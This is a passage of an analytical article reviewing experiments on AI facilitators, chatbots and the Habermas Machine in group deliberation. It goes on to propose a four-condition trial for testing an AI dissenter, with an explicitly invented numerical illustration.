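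A board that makes 40 decisions a year, half with the AI and half without, would need more than three years of its own meetings to reach 64 of each. It could instead rehearse on old cases from other organisations, with known outcomes and the names removed, and pool its results with other boards.

### Gentler forms of AI help

An AI dissenter should also have to outperform AI systems that help a group without opposing it. Researchers have run larger trials of these systems than of AI devil's advocates, but most of those trials did not measure whether the groups were right.

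*Bringing Everyone to the Table* did measure it. Groups of five spent ten minutes choosing among three fictional cities. Each member's fact sheet made Myloria look best, but the combined facts favoured Eldoron, so the groups started out leaning towards the wrong city. In some groups, GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds to draw out quiet members and keep a list of pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator, a single message urging them to share what they knew, or no help.

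| Help | Groups | Every member added a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 71 | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 70 | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| LLM facilitator | 70 | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the LLM mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without help, a moderate to large effect (0.61 standard deviations), but they did not choose the best city more often. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so a gain like the one in the hiring experiment is unlikely.

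The fourth column shows that in at least 40% of the groups with the LLM, members chose another city even though the facts already in the chat pointed to Eldoron. A good fact about Myloria was associated with a larger change in the group's choice than a good fact about Eldoron. A dissenter that argues for the neglected option might correct this, whereas a facilitator that only collects facts leaves members to weigh them as before. But the experiment did not include a dissenter, and every group leaned toward the wrong city, so it could not have measured an overturning rate.

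In the charity research, groups of three held five-minute discussions about how to divide a budget. The first study (204 people) compared three AI models as facilitators. The second (675 people) compared no facilitator, one that summarised and one that followed a list of principles for repairing discussions. The facilitator that followed principles came closest to a devil's advocate, because the problem it identified most often was agreement that was premature or lacked reasons. It did not significantly change how much members agreed, perhaps because agreement was already high, with a median score of 91 out of 100 after discussion in the first round.

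This facilitator did change what groups agreed on. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with it than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the facilitator that summarised. The researchers suggest that repeating one member's unusual proposal made it seem more legitimate. They had not planned this analysis, but the differences remain statistically significant after correcting for testing nine charities and two facilitators. So a "neutral" AI is not a neutral baseline, and a trial should check whether it moves groups towards particular options.

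Another approach is to prepare people before they talk. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three discussed one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

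The researchers scored the discussions on justification, respect and efforts to find agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. The 88 groups without opposing views showed no clear benefit. Those groups most lack an objector, so this result weakens the case for using the chatbot in place of a devil's advocate.

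The scores measure how people argued, and the experiment does not show whether they reached better conclusions. The same AI model played the chatbot and graded the discussions, so it may have favoured a style it had encouraged. The researchers compared its grades with those of a second model and checked 108 messages by hand, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested almost the opposite of a dissenter. Their system, the Habermas Machine, works as follows:

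1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. The AI drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and selects winners through a simulated election.
3. Members rank the selected statements and criticise the winner in private.
4. The AI revises the statement, and members rank the new versions.

In an experiment with 439 people in the UK, group members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were non-professionals who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. In a separate set of groups with no human mediator, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together.

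Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements gave minority opinions modestly more weight than their share of the group, about 36% for minorities that averaged 29% of members. Even so, the majority gained supporters more often (in 29% to 32% of discussions) than the minority did (20% to 26%). On a factual question, this shift toward the majority would help when the majority was right and entrench the error when it was wrong. The experiments cannot show which happened more often, because the policy questions had no answer key. The method seems better suited to wording a decision that most members can accept than to checking whether they have made a mistake.

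### A trial that would isolate the dissenter

The hiring experiment left open how much of its gain came from the AI's objections. A trial with four conditions could separate their effect from that of neutral messages and of extra time to think:

| Condition | What happens when a majority emerges |
|---|---|
| No AI | The group pauses for as long as it would take to read an AI message. |
| Neutral AI | The AI summarises the discussion and asks whether anyone has more to add. |
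| One-sided dissenter | The AI argues for a rival option. |
| Two-sided debate | One copy of the AI argues for the rival and another defends the majority's choice. |

The three AI conditions would use the same model, the same information and the same total number of words, so each side of the debate would get half as many words as the lone dissenter. The AI would not be given the right answer. Comparing the dissenter with the neutral AI would show what arguing against the majority adds, and comparing it with the debate would show whether it helps to have an AI argue the majority's case too.

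Within each condition, half of the groups would start out leaning towards the right answer and half towards a wrong one. Carro and colleagues balanced their judges' beliefs in this way. With a task like the choice of city, researchers could use the same facts in every group and change only who receives which ones. Every member's sheet would favour Myloria in the wrong-leaning groups and Eldoron in the right-leaning ones. Researchers would use the private vote to confirm that the sheets had produced the intended leaning.

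The result would be a correction rate and an overturning rate for each condition, which an organisation could combine with its own record. The rates in this example are invented:

| Condition | Correction rate | Overturning rate | Change if the majority is right 70% of the time | Change if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15% | 3% | +2.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Neutral AI | 25% | 5% | +4.0 points | −2.0 points |
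| One-sided dissenter | 40% | 15% | +1.5 points | −9.5 points |
| Two-sided debate | 38% | 7% | +6.5 points | −2.5 points |

On these numbers, the lone dissenter is the worst choice for both organisations, even though it corrects the most errors. The first should use a two-sided debate, and the second should let its groups decide without intervention.

The formula above gives 136 wrong-leaning groups per condition to detect a rise in the correction rate from 20% to 35%, and 138 right-leaning groups per condition to detect a rise in the overturning rate from 5% to 15%. With 140 of each per condition, the trial needs 1,120 groups, or 3,360 people in groups of three. Allowing for three planned comparisons between conditions would add about a third, and dropouts would add more. This is a large experiment, but Costello and colleagues recruited 3,996 people for their work on conspiracy theories.

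Groups of strangers in a text chat would still differ from a committee whose chair controls promotions. If one of the AI conditions did well, the next step would be to repeat it with established teams working on old cases, because their members have relationships to protect and may be less willing to change their votes.
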